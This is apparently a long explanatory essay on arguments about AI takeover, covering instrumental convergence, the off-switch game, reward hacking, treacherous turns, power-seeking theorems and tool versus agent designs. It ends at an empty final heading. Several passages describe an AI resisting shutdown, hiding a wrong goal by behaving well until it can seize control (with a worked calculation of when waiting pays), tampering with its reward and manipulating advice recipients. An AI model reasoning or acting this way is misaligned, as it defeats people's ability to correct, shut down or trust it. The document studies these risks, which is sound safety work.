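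Bostrom replies to LeCun's point about modest goals with the example of an agent that must make exactly 32 paperclips. If it had no other goals and no penalty for checking, it could keep recounting them and keep acquiring resources for more checks. But here too, even a small penalty would eventually make it stop. The coffee robot and the paperclip maker both show that a goal with no limits attached is dangerous. LeCun and Russell disagree about whether designers will think of all the limits that matter. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves theorems about how many goals give an agent reason to seek power, although critics question how much we can learn from them about trained systems.

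In another objection to the chess robot example, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) criticises Omohundro for applying his argument to the kind of AI that already exists. Real chess programs do nothing to protect themselves. They search only through board positions, so they cannot consider the possibility of a power cut. MIRI would reply that the argument applies once a system plans over events in the world. Stockfish, the leading chess program, captures pieces and restricts its opponent's options because this helps it win, and whenever its opponent blocks one plan it finds another. MIRI argues that a system needs the same persistence to finish any long project in an unpredictable world. It thinks early chatbots' apparent lack of goals was connected to their poor performance on long tasks.

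If the trouble comes from pursuing a fixed goal, one remedy is to leave the machine unsure of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analysed a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. Let *U* be the value to the person of the robot's planned action. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is E[*U*], the average of the values it thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. If it turns itself off, the value is 0. If it announces its plan and lets the person switch it off, a person who judges correctly will do so only when *U* is negative, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never lower than the other two. For example, if the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10, going ahead is worth 2 on average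 and letting the person decide is worth 6.

The robot has a reason to preserve the switch only while it is unsure of the action's value and trusts the person's judgement. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, and knows that the person presses the switch by mistake one time in ten, it expects 9 from waiting and 10 from going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not give an off switch to a toddler who is its only passenger. A system far more capable than we are might have similar doubts about adults' judgement. Developers would also need a way to train the right kind of uncertainty into a system, and they may not be able to control what it learns in training.

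### Why the goal may be wrong

A persistent, resourceful machine would be very useful if it had the right goal. People who fear a takeover describe three ways it could end up with the wrong goal.

An AI's makers may leave something out of its goal, as Forbin did when he built Colossus to keep the peace. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that has to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances. Turner observes that such a machine could correctly predict that people would disapprove. It would carry on because its goal gives their disapproval no weight. In his lecture slides, Russell traces the problem to how researchers define intelligence. They call a machine intelligent if it achieves its own objectives, but people benefit only if it achieves theirs. When the objectives differ, a more capable AI produces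 a worse outcome for people.

Incomplete goals already cause trouble on a small scale. A system can score well without doing what its developers wanted the score to measure, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes such a system as technically satisfying our instructions while violating our intentions. Turner mentions a game-playing program that died to avoid reaching a level where points were harder to score.

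In the debate on instrumental convergence, LeCun objected that nobody would be foolish enough to give a very powerful machine a bad objective. He remarked that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that the company had still given the wrong objective to software that reaches billions of people for hours a day. He conceded that Facebook was fortunately able to change it. That was possible partly because the software did nothing to prevent the change, whereas a system that reasoned like the chess robot might resist.

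A system may also learn a goal that nobody stated. In one small example, a program learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. MIRI considers this a more basic problem than badly worded goals, because the wording of a goal matters only if developers can give a system that goal. In MIRI's view, training can shape what a system does but offers no way to install a particular goal or confirm that it is there.

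Turner gives a larger scenario, which he admits is too specific to be likely. Developers reward a group of agents for completing tasks. Staying alive, gaining resources and forming alliances with other AIs all help with the tasks, so the agents come to value them for their own sake, and later take power from people to get more of them. The best objection is again that networks usually generalise much as their trainers hope. However, a real chance to take power would be unlike anything in training.

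The remaining possibility is that the system learns to pursue reward itself. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, returns to his chess robot, which will have an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. He compares it to the laboratory rats that had wires in the pleasure centres of their brains and pressed a button all day instead of eating. Turner reports that a program trained to play Pong did something similar. A second program was estimating its reward, and the Pong player learned to exploit the estimate by hitting the ball back and forth for ever.

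A machine that seeks only to raise its own score could still be dangerous. Anyone who can reset the score or turn the machine off is a threat to that goal, so the machine has the usual reasons to seize control of the register that stores its score and defend it. Omohundro thought designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal as winning real games of chess. That works if designers write the goal down, but a network that learns from rewards may still come to pursue the reward itself, like the model in Marks's example that pursues the thumbs-up button.

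### Why the fault may stay hidden

Bostrom explains why developers might not discover and correct a wrong goal when they test a model. An agent whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi may get the most decimals by being helpful while it depends on people, so it behaves impeccably. If it later expects to get more by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Researchers call this a treacherous turn. MIRI describes the strategy as lying low and acting nice until there is an opportunity to seize power, and notes that even fairly unintelligent people can manage that.

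Some invented numbers show when waiting makes sense. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of taking control if it tries today, and its developers will erase its goal if it fails. In a few years its chance of success would be 60 per cent, and it estimates a 70 per cent chance that it will still be running with the same goal by then. Waiting gives it a 42 per cent chance, so it waits. But if it were almost certain that its developers would replace it within months, as they do with most current models, its chance from waiting could fall below 1 per cent, and it would do better to act at once. The argument therefore applies best to systems that expect to last, or that expect their successors to share their goals. Other systems might make early, clumsy attempts that would warn us. MIRI fears that people would conclude from these attempts that deception was not a serious threat, because the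 first deceptive systems were bad at it.

Ordinary testing would be a poor way to catch an AI that behaves well until it can take control. MIRI compares it to giving a candidate for high office power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. Punishing suspicious reasoning during training might only teach the system to hide it. Engineers normally make a technology safe by letting it fail and improving it, but Tivy (2023) points out in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* that this only works if they can turn off the failed version, clean up and start again. Tivy also disputes the claim that AI could never escape human control because a machine is just a tool, since a tool cleverer than its user might win a fight between them.

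The careful version of this argument is that a trustworthy system and a patient, untrustworthy one would both pass the tests, so passing them doesn't show which one we have. Anyone who goes further and cites good behaviour as a sign of danger is open to the complaint that nothing could count against their view, since they can treat every instance of good behaviour as cunning. Other kinds of evidence could distinguish the two systems. Developers can look inside the network or build tests that the system can't distinguish from real use, and several of the controls on Belrose's list would help. But in 2024 Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of networks, said it was ridiculous to conclude from progress in his field that "we are on top of this".

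Another problem with the argument is that it explains how an AI could hide a wrong goal from its developers, but gives no reason to think the AI would have one.

### Default outcome or serious possibility

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, state the strongest version of the case in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in every kind of ability. *The Problem*, which their colleagues wrote independently of the book and the two men reviewed, makes the same claim. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. A single system would have a 90 per cent chance of meeting all four conditions for a takeover only if the four factors averaged about 97 per cent each.

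MIRI's figure is so high because it expects current methods to produce misaligned AI. It argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us, so hoping for a good one is like hoping to win the lottery. This resembles Carlsmith's counting argument and has the same weakness, but MIRI does say something about how training selects goals. It expects training to find simple goals that match the intended one for a while and then diverge from it, basing this largely on an analogy with human evolution. It adds that many problems will appear only in systems strong enough to defeat us, so developers will have to solve them on the first attempt. It doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because few people could tell a workable solution from a fatal one.

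Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) is about as pessimistic, for a different reason. It predicts that without a technical breakthrough, a superintelligence will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits from doing so, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies. Byrnes begins by asking how an AI could run a successful company for years or invent a new kind of science. Random actions would never achieve this, so something has to find the actions that work. He sees only two practical ways to do that: the AI can imitate people who already know what to do, or it can search for whatever actions produce the outcome it wants. He calls the second consequentialism.

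Byrnes believes that language models get almost all their ability from imitating people, and that they aren't ruthless because most of those people aren't. A system that searches for whatever works has nothing to keep it from being ruthless unless somebody adds it, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how. He argues that such a system would turn a rule against lying into a rule against getting caught, and would follow an instruction to make a person happy by maximising the probability that the person is happy, perhaps by drugging them.

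Byrnes doesn't think imitation alone can lead to superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after thousands of years. Humanity invented language, science and industry with nobody to copy. To do something comparable, the models would need a way to decide which of their new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks errors would accumulate unless ideas were selected by their results. Over the centuries, this selection would reduce the influence of what the models had learned from people.

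A reader objected that an AI built on human imitation might become a consequentialist with human-like goals, which is roughly what people are. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate what a person knows at a given moment but not how the person learns, so open-ended learning would have to come from something other than imitation. The reader also doubted that imitation still accounts for most of what language models can do. This doubt is reasonable, since reinforcement learning has contributed to recent gains in coding and mathematics. But it doesn't clearly help the optimists, because reinforcement learning is one of the methods Byrnes expects to produce ruthlessness. If it has made models much more capable without making them more ruthless, that counts against his argument. If they have become more ruthless, the danger may come from language models sooner than he expected.

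Most people who worry about AI are less pessimistic than this. Byrnes describes this larger group, in what he calls a caricature, as putting the chance of extinction between 5 and 50 per cent. He associates them with Anthropic's staff and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They think careless programming, a race between companies or somebody's malice could produce a ruthless superintelligence, but they don't expect one by default. They may worry just as much about bioterrorists or dictators using AI.

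The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio took a moderate position in the debate on instrumental convergence. He was not sure that people could solve misalignment, but he thought it reasonable to expect that they would. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving it, while Russell was not, given what was at stake. Bengio also worried that one greedy or foolish person could release a dangerous system even if safe designs were available. Omohundro, whose chess robot example did much to start the debate, wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that giving AI human-compatible goals is extremely hard.

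The moderate version uses the same steps but requires only that training *might* produce a dangerous goal and that developers *might* miss it. On this view, LeCun's safeguards and Belrose's controls make a takeover less likely, but they would have to be almost perfectly reliable to make the risk negligible. The same objections weaken the strong version more, because doubt about any one step would bring its estimate below 90 per cent.

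The largest practical disagreement is over whether trial and error can work. If weaker systems have the same faults as stronger ones, developers can find them early, and Belrose and Pope's plan of using each generation to control the next might work. Moderates can hope for this and support further development under strict controls. MIRI thinks using unaligned AI to align a superintelligence is unsound, and it wants a worldwide halt, with advanced AI work confined to a limited number of monitored sites.

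The two groups also have reason to interpret the behaviour of current models differently. Byrnes says that well-behaved language models are no evidence either way about a superintelligence, because it will work on different principles. Those who expect superintelligence to come from further training of today's models have to treat the models' behaviour as evidence, whether or not it is reassuring.

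## Do most goals give a reason to seek power?

Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot each have a reason to stay switched on, but two examples can't establish that most goals would give an AI such a reason. People who fear a takeover need the general claim for their argument, because nobody knows which goals training will produce. Since 2019, several researchers have tried to prove versions of it mathematically. Critics mostly accept the proofs but question what follows from them.

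### Four outcomes

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same distribution and assume there are no ties. Each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the most valuable, so staying on is best with probability 3/4. If staying on lets the agent choose among *k* outcomes, the probability is *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 10/11 for ten outcomes and 1000/1001 for a thousand.

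We can get the same answer by counting. There are 24 ways to assign the values 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the four outcomes. Six of them give the 10 to shutdown, and the other eighteen give it to an outcome the agent can reach only by staying on.

Staying on is the better choice only because it leads to more places. The example contains no other people, no resources to compete for and no downside to staying on.

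### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) extends this reasoning to Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In each state, the agent chooses an action that takes it to another state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0, only the next state's reward counts, and at 1, only the average reward in the long run does.

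Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*, they calculate it as

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V** is the discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent had no control over starting there. E averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, since the agent can only collect that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can move from a state to any of three others and stay there, the first state has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

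Turner and colleagues' theorems compare two actions. Suppose the futures open after one action include a copy of the futures open after the other, so that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Suppose also that the agent can reach those states only through these two actions. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states make the action with more futures optimal as make the other one optimal. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions.

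Designers often model shutdown as a state the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid any one such state when they could settle elsewhere, so they tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a ghost that would end the game immediately, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's usual score.

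These results require demanding conditions: a finite number of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and an optimal policy. The theorem that covers every discount rate also requires symmetries that Turner and colleagues call hard to satisfy. The result about shutdown applies more widely but requires an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. Counting every rearrangement of a reward function equally also leaves out the role of designers, who, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, usually try to choose a good one.

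The theorems also don't show that an agent would harm anyone. By the same reasoning, an optimal robot in a room with a vase tends not to break it straight away, because that would close off options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

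### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability, because trained networks are rarely optimal. The condition applies to any procedure whose choices depend on an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever a setting leads it to choose death, swapping some of the values in that setting leads it to choose survival. If every setting that leads to death has *n* such swaps, and they all produce different settings, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. In the example with four outcomes, *n* is 3.

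Very stupid procedures can pass this test. A procedure that reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only on a 1 is retargetable, and so is one that picks an outcome at random, but one that always chooses death is not.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Suppose training rewards an agent for each item it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, but the nearest sword is several rooms away. If an algorithm can explore those rooms but still trains an agent to stay in the first one, keys must be worth more than swords. Swapping the two rewards would make the algorithm train an agent that leaves. DQN, an older algorithm, can't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of these rewards will make it leave.

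Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods tend to be more retargetable. They speculate that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning would, for most reward settings, produce agents that seek power in the real world. This assumes that different rewards would give an agent different internal goals, just as changing a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. The mathematics doesn't establish this.

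Turner has become more cautious about his claims. In his 2022 dissertation, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent. In the same year, he argued that rewards change a network during training without necessarily becoming what the network pursues. If so, we can't predict what a network will do just from the best policy for the reward function it was trained on. He now thinks that the focus on optimal policies was misleading, and that his work with Tadepalli is more likely to apply to realistic agents.

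*The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats his warning and treats it as an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It also describes how Krakovna and Kramar (2023) moved from optimal policies to learned goals, arguing that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument depends heavily on which of the compatible goals training favours, which was also the weak point of Carlsmith's counting argument.

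By 2024, Turner had rejected part of the case for alarm. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he wrote that there is no good evidence that future language models will become an existential risk by themselves, "even without being prompted towards a large-scale task". He still worried that people would turn models into agents and give them large projects, and that competition would push companies to automate economic decisions. Companies now routinely build agents from language models, so his change of mind is less reassuring about the agents of 2026 than about chatbots.

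### How much power would an agent want?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a takeover requires a much stronger claim than the one people usually defend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain means, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.
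- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results.

The first two make up the weak form of instrumental convergence, and the last is the strong form. Thorstad illustrates the difference with his own attitude to money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

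One common defence of the strong form is that developers will soon deploy misaligned agents, and that such agents would seek enough power to disempower us. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. For the argument to work, the system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or want something else so much that it outweighed that harm.

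Thorstad doubts that known training failures support anything so extreme. One agent was trained to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then caused deforestation elsewhere. These were simple systems, and he thinks language models understand morality and instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

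That exchange is weak evidence, because a superintelligence might recognise a monstrous plan, as the model did, without caring enough to reject it. But Thorstad's point about degree doesn't depend on the exchange. Anyone who argues from "slightly wrong goals" to "goals worth overthrowing humanity for" still has to justify that step.

Thorstad also argues that the theorems don't fill this gap. They concern avoiding shutdown. An AI's ability to avoid shutdown would help explain why we couldn't stop it if it were already trying to disempower us, but not why it would try. "Power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales can seek it. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

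One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can move between but never leave. In each of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the example with four outcomes, replacing shutdown with nine dream states would give twelve outcomes, three of which involve staying on. The best of the twelve would be in Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4. If the counting argument is right, we could therefore make most agents harmless by adding enough dream states. A defender can reply that an intelligent agent would see the dream states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but says it means giving up the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

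Dreamland does not refute Omohundro's informal argument. A robot that wants to play chess can't play it in Dreamland, however many dream states there are, so it still has a reason to stay out. But this argument depends on what the robot wants, whereas we were supposed to be able to learn something from the theorems without knowing that. Thorstad and Gallow both conclude that we need more substantial assumptions about what AI systems will be like.

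Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about how an agent will behave by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he is law-abiding by luck. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, the great majority of rearrangements favour a crime, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one. He thinks an imperfectly trained superintelligence could likewise still reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. This is probably the most serious problem for the theorems, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have good values. A defender can answer that we have much more experience of how people's values turn out than of how a superintelligence's would. Thorstad concludes only that the leading defences do not establish the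 strong form.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give the best reply on the question of degree in *Misalignment or misuse?*, where they answer Nate Sharadin. He argues that extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than moderate power, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks too. They respond that an AI far superior to us could take over easily, so the drawbacks would be small. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. A goal like "maximize pleasure" has no limit in time or space, so more resources would keep helping, unlike with "have fun tonight". Even if there were a more direct way to achieve a goal, a system able to do many things at once could use it and also seek power, just as people who know that water is essential for survival still look after their health in other ways.

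Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also consider an AI that follows a jumble of learned habits rather than a single goal. They argue that it could probably still plan, and that some of its habits might involve seeking power, because training selects habits partly for their usefulness. They cite Carlsmith's suggestion that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Thorstad makes the opposite claim about human nature, and neither side offers data. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's reply gives a plausible route to the strong form, but only for an AI that has an open-ended goal, expects an easy victory and doesn't care enough about the people it would overpower.

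### A more general result

Thorstad had earlier described five challenges to the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney responded to that paper and to Gallow by trying to find what was right in the idea. He models an agent moving through a decision tree that ends in various outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a "lottery", a set of probabilities for the outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance of one and a 30 per cent chance of another. The agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected value, judged by its own goals. It has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

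Tarsney assumes very little about the agent's goals. He assumes that swapping the values of two outcomes doesn't make a set of goals more or less likely, that every range of possible goals has some probability above zero, and that the agent almost certainly doesn't value every outcome equally. The values don't have to be independent, as they were in the example with four outcomes, or be rewards that add up over time. He then compares two positions, X and Y, in four ways.

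| How X gives more power than Y | What an agent with random goals will do |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others besides | More likely to choose X than Y |
| X's range of lotteries extends beyond Y's in every direction | Almost certain to choose X |
| X offers more than Y, but only after we swap the labels of some outcomes | At least as likely to choose X as Y |
| After such a swap, X's range extends beyond Y's in every direction | More likely to choose X than Y |

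The first row supports the usual claim about survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so it has only one lottery left. If it survives, it can get roughly the same lottery by sitting still, and it can also do other things. The argument doesn't depend on counting states, so it avoids the Dreamland objection as long as the agent could still enter Dreamland later. Money and computing power nearly fit the second row, since they help with almost anything. An agent will accept a small enough risk to gain more power in that sense.

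In practice, positions are rarely so easy to rank, because most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking every position by power can predict what an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. For example, suppose an agent has two options that affect the chances of four outcomes. The first lets it rule out one outcome of its choice and get an equal chance of the other three. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, so it scores 1 with the first option and 5/6 with the second. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, so it scores 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. We can't say which option gives more power until we know something about what the agents want.

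The uncertainty mostly disappears when an agent has a chance of near-total control. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent of this kind, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence will be more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a real chance of dominating the world. It may be of little use when an AI has many strong rivals, because seeking power would then be risky and require it to give up other things it wants.

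He also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would defer to any member who asked for a different topping, each member has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power, at least in part, when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Such competition seems likely with an AI whose goals conflict with ours, but Tarsney leaves the details for later work. He also says he has not argued that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He has established a version of the weak form and shown when it comes closest to the strong one.

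### Goals with limits

Real developers can try to limit how far ahead a system looks, how much it wants and what it may do. We can calculate the effect of a short time horizon by adding a step to the example with four outcomes. Suppose staying on first takes the agent to a corridor worth *h*, and then to the best of the three outcomes, worth *m*, where it remains. Shutting down gives it *s* from the start. Staying on is better when (1 − γ)*h* + γ*m* is greater than *s*. If all the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1/2 + γ/4. A very patient agent (γ near 1) prefers to stay on about 3/4 of the time, but one that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) has no bias either way. Turner and colleagues similarly find that extra options make no difference when γ is 0. But companies want agents for long projects, and a system that ignores the future is poorly suited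 to them.

A goal that is easy to satisfy gives an agent less reason to resist shutdown. Suppose the agent considers each outcome either good enough or not, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being good enough, independently of the rest. The agent prefers to stay on only if shutdown isn't good enough and at least one of the other three outcomes is, which happens about 10 per cent of the time. It prefers to shut down about 0.1 per cent of the time, so when it has a preference, it nearly always prefers to stay on. But about 90 per cent of the time it has no preference, and even a tiny penalty for resisting would make it comply. An easy goal loses this advantage if the agent tries to maximise its certainty that the goal has been met, like Bostrom's paperclip maker that keeps recounting.

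Rules make more difference, because they concern what an agent does as well as what it achieves. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can choose among five actions. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a version in which every action except climbing down leads to death. If an agent ranks the actions themselves, regardless of their consequences, at least four times as many of its possible settings lead it to choose a fatal action as the safe one. The bias towards survival comes from caring about results. Turner and Tadepalli think systems that care only about actions are less worrying but also less useful.

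A more practical design would pursue results within rules, as a law-abiding person does. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh any advantage of having it. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still tend to seek power. But developers know something about their systems and deliberately train them to be obedient, so this assumption is a poor guide to what they build.

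The rules would also have to cover the right actions. An agent forbidden to resist shutdown could still have a reason to gather money and influence by permitted means, and that money and influence might later make people reluctant to shut it down. It would be less of a threat than Colossus, but people would have to monitor what it accumulated as well as whether it obeyed.

### The version that survives

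The weak form of the claim holds up, which is that an agent that plans for the long term and cares about results will usually find it useful to keep running and to keep or widen its options, unless something else in its goals weighs against this. That is enough to answer LeCun and Zador's argument that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to protect itself. It also gives developers good reason to test whether agents resist shutdown, and to be careful about giving open-ended goals to systems that control a lot of resources.

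The strong form remains unproven. It could be true of a particular system, and Tarsney's result suggests that the most worrying case would be a system with limitless aims and a good chance of complete control. To show that a real system was like this, we would need evidence about what it values, whether it would keep to its rules and what it would expect to lose by trying to take control. The weak form makes it hard to treat the probability of a motive in the takeover formula as negligible, but it cannot justify a probability close to the 97 per cent average that MIRI's estimate requires.

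## Will AI stay a tool when agents are more useful?

The argument that AI will seek power applies to systems that make long-term plans and act on them. If developers built AI only to answer questions and recommend actions, the argument would apply to few systems. Since at least 2012, people have debated whether developers could limit AI in this way and whether anyone would pay for it.

### Showing the plan and leaving the action to people

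The best-known early proposal came from Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute, partly because it seemed to ignore the difference between a tool and an agent.

Karnofsky's model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and then displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the program would lead it to trick anyone into following its advice. Karnofsky said that tools and agents both start by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximize some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives.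 Programmers can choose the tool version wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows. Karnofsky believed they could do this with nearly all existing software and expected the same of far more intelligent systems.

Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if a superintelligent agent were switched on, even if the best available experts had built it and checked its goal as carefully as they could. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. A tool would let people see what plans a proposed goal led to before they gave that goal to an agent.

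Karnofsky also answered three objections. Some people thought an AI would have to become an agent to improve itself, but he replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop. Another objection was that an AI would need to act to gather data, and he replied that it could recommend what data to collect. Others predicted that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky thought anyone that reckless would ignore safety research too, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This last answer is less convincing now, because he assumed that most people would still consider it dangerous to let a computer act until they were very sure of it. Established companies now sell agents to ordinary customers.

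### What can go wrong with advice

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute later that year. He agreed that a tool might be the best design but argued that the phrase "display the plan" leaves out most of the difficulty. A very capable planner might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. Users would soon ask for plans they could understand, and the program would then have to choose between explanations by predicting how each would change the users' beliefs.

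Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. If the program takes the effects of its own answer into account, it might report that the patient will certainly die soon, because it predicts that the patient will then despair and commit suicide. The disease would be gone at no cost, and the program would have done nothing except answer the question.

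Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software is a tool. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without the driver's input. People notice the programs that require their input, but these are a small minority because requesting input is usually more trouble than it is worth. His point about this trouble doesn't depend on any theory of superintelligence, and it has held up well.

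### Many services and no single agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the tool view much further in *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler (2019) argued that AI could surpass people at every task without any one system being a superintelligent agent, an arrangement he called "comprehensive AI services". A translation service, for example, might improve with deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. But each job ends once the text is translated, so the service doesn't need money or long-term plans.

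Designing new AI would itself be a set of services, with some systems proposing designs and others building and testing them or monitoring them in use. AI could therefore improve very quickly without any system rewriting itself. Drexler described cancer research the same way. People would use separate systems to model cells, design experiments and criticise proposals, rather than telling one agent to cure cancer, and doctors and regulators would oversee the work as they do now. He did expect agents to exist, but in a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, he said that they "are not central, they are products".

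To address the worry about manipulation, Drexler proposed changing how developers score advice. Suppose an adviser is considering two investment plans. The client would gain 10 from the first but has only a 30 per cent chance of accepting it, and would gain 6 from the second with a 90 per cent chance of accepting it. If developers score the adviser by the client's expected gain, given the chance of acceptance, the plans are worth 3 and 5.4. The adviser will recommend the second, and can also raise its score by pressing the client to say yes. If they score each plan by how well it would turn out *if the client adopted it*, the plans are worth 10 and 6, and the adviser cannot raise its score through persuasion. This also deals with the patient's case, provided developers can train a system to follow such a rule. Drexler warned that competition might still favour systems that tell clients what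 they like to hear.

He also expected people to let machines act when speed decides the result, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but he saw little pressure to hand strategy over to AI. Strategic decisions are slower, and a system that could make excellent ones could equally well offer a set of excellent options, from which a leader in a hurry could choose in seconds. Senior decision-makers also like to keep their authority.

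Drexler conceded that there was "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. Services that can build anything can build a dangerous agent, and he thought somebody probably would build a general-purpose agent unless others actively prevented it. He also conceded that interacting services might start to behave like an agent without anybody planning it. He thought agents with open-ended aims, such as making as much money as possible, were a particularly difficult problem.

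Drexler had also expected specialised systems to do specialised jobs. Instead, developers built general language models that can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He later acknowledged that these models had made general agents easier to build than he had thought, but he still considered a collection of limited services safer.

### Why buyers might prefer agents

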